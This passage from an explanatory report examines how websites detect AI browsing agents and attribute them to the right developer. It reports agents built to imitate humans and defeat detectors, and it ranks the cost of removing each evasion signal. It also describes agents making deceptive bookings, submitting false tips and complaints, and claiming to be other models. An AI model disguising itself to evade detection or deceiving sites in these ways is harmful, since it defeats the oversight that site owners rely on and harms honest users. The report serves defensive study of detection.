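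Nilforushan and colleagues tested that harder case by running their own agent, designed to imitate people, against AgentShield, a pair of detectors that another team had released. AgentShield flagged all 139 recorded visits by ordinary agents but none of the ten by the imitating agent. It also missed all ten visits by a publicly available imitation tool.

Ten visits are too few to establish a detection rate of zero. If AgentShield really caught 26% of such visits, it would still miss ten in a row about one time in 20:

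(1 − 0.26)^10 ≈ 0.05

The 139 ordinary visits came from the AgentShield team's own published logs, so the perfect score on them may be too favourable. Even so, the fall is far too large to be due to chance.

The researchers next trained new classifiers on the imitators' visits. These classifiers separated the publicly available tool from people almost perfectly but did much worse on the researchers' own agent, with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.78 depending on the kind of behaviour examined. The human comparison data came from only 11 visits by six people, all of whom worked on AgentShield.

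| Detector | Ordinary agents caught | Imitators caught | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three detectors trained on people and bots (Choudhary and colleagues) | 61–70% | Not tested | All ordinary agents caught |
| Detectors trained on agents as well (Choudhary and colleagues) | 100% | 100% | Not needed |
| AgentShield against a public imitation tool (Nilforushan and colleagues) | 100% | 0 of 10 | Nearly perfect separation |
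| AgentShield against a purpose-built imitator (Nilforushan and colleagues) | 100% | 0 of 10 | Partial separation |

Retraining also restored most of the detector's performance when Lugoloobi and colleagues changed the timing or instructions of the models they were trying to identify. But all these researchers knew which visits came from agents because they had launched the agents themselves. A site owner who has failed to notice an agent imitating a person will have recorded its visits as human, and retraining on those records would teach the detector to accept that agent.

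To retrain the detector usefully, the owner needs another way to label visits. Canary credentials, such as fake passwords, can supply a few labels. A visitor that tries one is an intruder, however human it looks, and the owner can then study its earlier behaviour. These labels will cover only the intruders that try the fake credentials, so they may miss the most careful ones.

### What each signal costs to remove

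The table ranks signals by how much an operator has to spend or give up to remove them, from least to most. The order is a judgement, since no study has measured this for every signal.

| Signal | What removing it costs | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the user-agent string | A few seconds | Once |
| Network address | A small rental fee | Whenever a site blocks the address |
| One program's odd strings or settings | Some hours of programming | Once for each oddity |
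| Contradictions between the connection, headers and browser | Skilled engineering | Once, with repairs as browsers change |
| Unnatural pointer movement, typing and pauses | A research project, or a copy of somebody else's tool | Once |
| High speed and volume | Much of the benefit of using agents | On every visit |
| An act the goal requires, such as using a stolen password | The goal itself | Every time |

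The first row explains why the FBI warns that attackers may change their user-agent strings partway through an attack. Planted instructions are hard to place in the table because many current models ignore them without any disadvantage to the operator, but an agent told to distrust everything it reads may also reject information it needs.

The last column matters as much as the middle one. Imitating a person's typing may take months of research, but once somebody releases a tool that does it, other operators can use it with almost no effort. A signal that takes a lot of work to fake only the first time can therefore work well for years and then fail within weeks.

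An agent that slows down to avoid detection gets less done for its operator on each visit. If a museum employee normally opens 30 records a day, an agent keeping to that pace would need about 333 days to copy 10,000 records. During that time, the museum might change the password or notice the account being used at odd hours.

Signals that come from the harmful act itself should stay useful longest, because changing an agent's software doesn't change what its goal requires. Someone who wants to enter the museum's staff pages with a stolen password can switch browsers or models, or make the agent type more like a human, but the agent still has to try the password.

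However, a long-lasting signal isn't necessarily a strong one. A thief with a stolen password has to log in, but so does every employee, so a login alone is weak evidence of theft. A canary credential is unusual in providing a signal that is both long-lasting and strong.

### When every request looks legitimate

Suppose an operator wants to resell Saturday tables at a popular restaurant. The operator's agents book 12 of the 40 tables through the website, using a different home connection, an ordinary browser, a plausible name and a working telephone number for each booking. None of the agents triggers a canary, has a request refused or opens a page it shouldn't see, so each booking looks legitimate on its own.

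To make money, though, the operator needs other people to sit at the tables. Either the name on each booking changes before Saturday or the guests give a name that isn't theirs. If one booking a week normally changes hands and this week nine do, the restaurant has a signal that doesn't depend on the agents' software. The operator could weaken this signal by booking two tables instead of 12, but would then earn a sixth as much. The restaurant could also stop bookings from changing hands, which would hurt the resale business whether agents or people had made the bookings.

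This supports the argument for signals based on the harmful act, but the signal comes late, because the restaurant has already turned honest diners away by the time the names change. The signal also depends on repetition, since a single table booked out of spite and left empty looks the same as one booked by a guest who fell ill.

The false homicide tip in Philadelphia is a harder case because it took only one ordinary request. When a single legitimate-looking request can complete the harm, there will be no later signal to detect, so the site has to check the request's content before acting on it.

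Some sites suffer harm merely because a visitor isn't a person. In a university's online opinion survey, for example, even a polite, plausible answer from an AI agent spoils the data. Because the organisers have no separate harmful act to look for, they have to either rely on signs of automation, which become less reliable as agents get better at imitating people, or recruit participants whose identity they have already checked.

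### Two views of the contest

Defenders can make evasion harder by combining layers of detection, because an imitator then has to get every layer right at once. Kang and colleagues could tell three agents apart by behaviour when the agents' network traffic was almost identical. Nilforushan and colleagues built a detector that raised an alarm if any of its three components did. It caught all 36 visits by versions of their agent with an incomplete disguise, but none of the 12 visits by the version with the complete disguise.

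One company's detector can also catch bots that another's misses. *FP-Inconsistent* reports that one bot service got 72% of its requests past DataDome but only 5% past BotD, while another got 3% past DataDome and 40% past BotD. A site using both detectors would have caught nearly all the traffic from either service. But false alarms also add up, so two detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of human visitors can together flag almost 2%.

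Defenders can also change their traps easily. A site can rename its canary accounts every week, which makes an attacker's list of known traps out of date. If several sites share what they find, then once one site catches an agent, the others may catch it too.

Attackers have an advantage because they can practise in private. An operator can download a published detector and run an agent against it hundreds of times without its developers ever finding out. If a detector runs only on the vendor's servers, the vendor has a chance to notice the practice. Deployed defences aren't much of an obstacle either. In a test on live websites, Nilforushan and colleagues' agent reached the page in 89% of attempts, and the best earlier published result was 77%.

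Agents that run in a customer's own browser are a more basic problem because they can look like the customer without any disguise. In early 2025, McGinley-Stempel reported in *Detecting AI agent use & abuse* that Reddit and YouTube blocked agents hosted in data centres but not one running on the tester's own computer. His company sells detection tools, but later data support his report. Nilforushan and colleagues searched visits recorded by Wang and colleagues for contradictions between browser and connection. They found them in 1,954 of 1,983 visits by ChatGPT Agent and Manus, which run in the cloud, but in only one of 5,190 visits by five agents on local machines.

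A site can still examine how such an agent clicks and types, but none of the agents in that study was trying to disguise this. As agents come to behave more like people, a detector has to flag more people to keep catching the agents, and it would be useless if the two behaved identically. People whose browsing is unusual, for example because they use assistive software, would probably be among the first to be wrongly flagged. Nilforushan and colleagues acknowledge that their false positive rates don't cover assistive tools, privacy extensions or mobile browsers.

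Present evidence suggests that attackers are likely to have the advantage in hiding that a visitor is an agent, and defenders in noticing harm that takes several steps. That is acceptable for a shop, which loses nothing when a well-disguised assistant buys a pair of shoes, but not for the survey organisers, who need their respondents to be human.

### False attribution

A site may correctly recognise a visitor as an AI agent and still blame the wrong company. This happened by accident in the study by Wang and colleagues, because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome shared a browser fingerprint on a Mac. Every Atlas visit had that fingerprint, but only some visits by the other two agents did, so a classifier that used only browser properties learned to label any visit with that fingerprint "Atlas". A site relying on that classifier would have blamed OpenAI, which makes Atlas, for some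 visits by Anthropic's Claude for Chrome.

Detectors are likely to mistake other agents for popular products. If a detector's training data reflect real traffic, it will assign a fingerprint shared by several agents to whichever one produces it most often, and that agent's developer will get complaints about the others.

An operator could also deliberately make its agent look like someone else's. It could send a shop abusive requests under the name of a rival's shopping assistant to get the assistant banned, and an intruder might use a well-known name to direct investigators to the wrong company. Copying a name takes seconds, and agents caught in honeypots have often claimed to be models they were not. It is harder to imitate how another agent clicks or writes, but recordings of many agents are public, so a match in style doesn't prove an agent's identity either.

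The best evidence against false attribution is something an imitator couldn't have had, such as a valid signature on a request. Signatures protect a company from blame for requests that others send in its name. But a missing signature doesn't rule out the company's agent, which can misbehave in requests it never signed.

When requests are unsigned, the site owner can compare private records with the developer's to check whether the developer's agent sent them. The comparison is stronger if the owner withholds a detail. Suppose an agent submitted an invented complaint to a town council. The council could send the developer the date and subject of the complaint but not the false name in it. If the developer finds a matching run in its transcripts and can supply the name, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. An outsider who had copied the agent's style would have left no such run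 in the developer's transcripts. The stolen credentials that connected OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face breach were a match of this kind.

A developer that finds nothing may have deleted the transcript or searched badly, so its denial is weaker evidence than a match. Until somebody confirms the source, the owner should record only what the evidence supports, such as "visitor calling itself Atlas" or "fingerprint shared by Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome".
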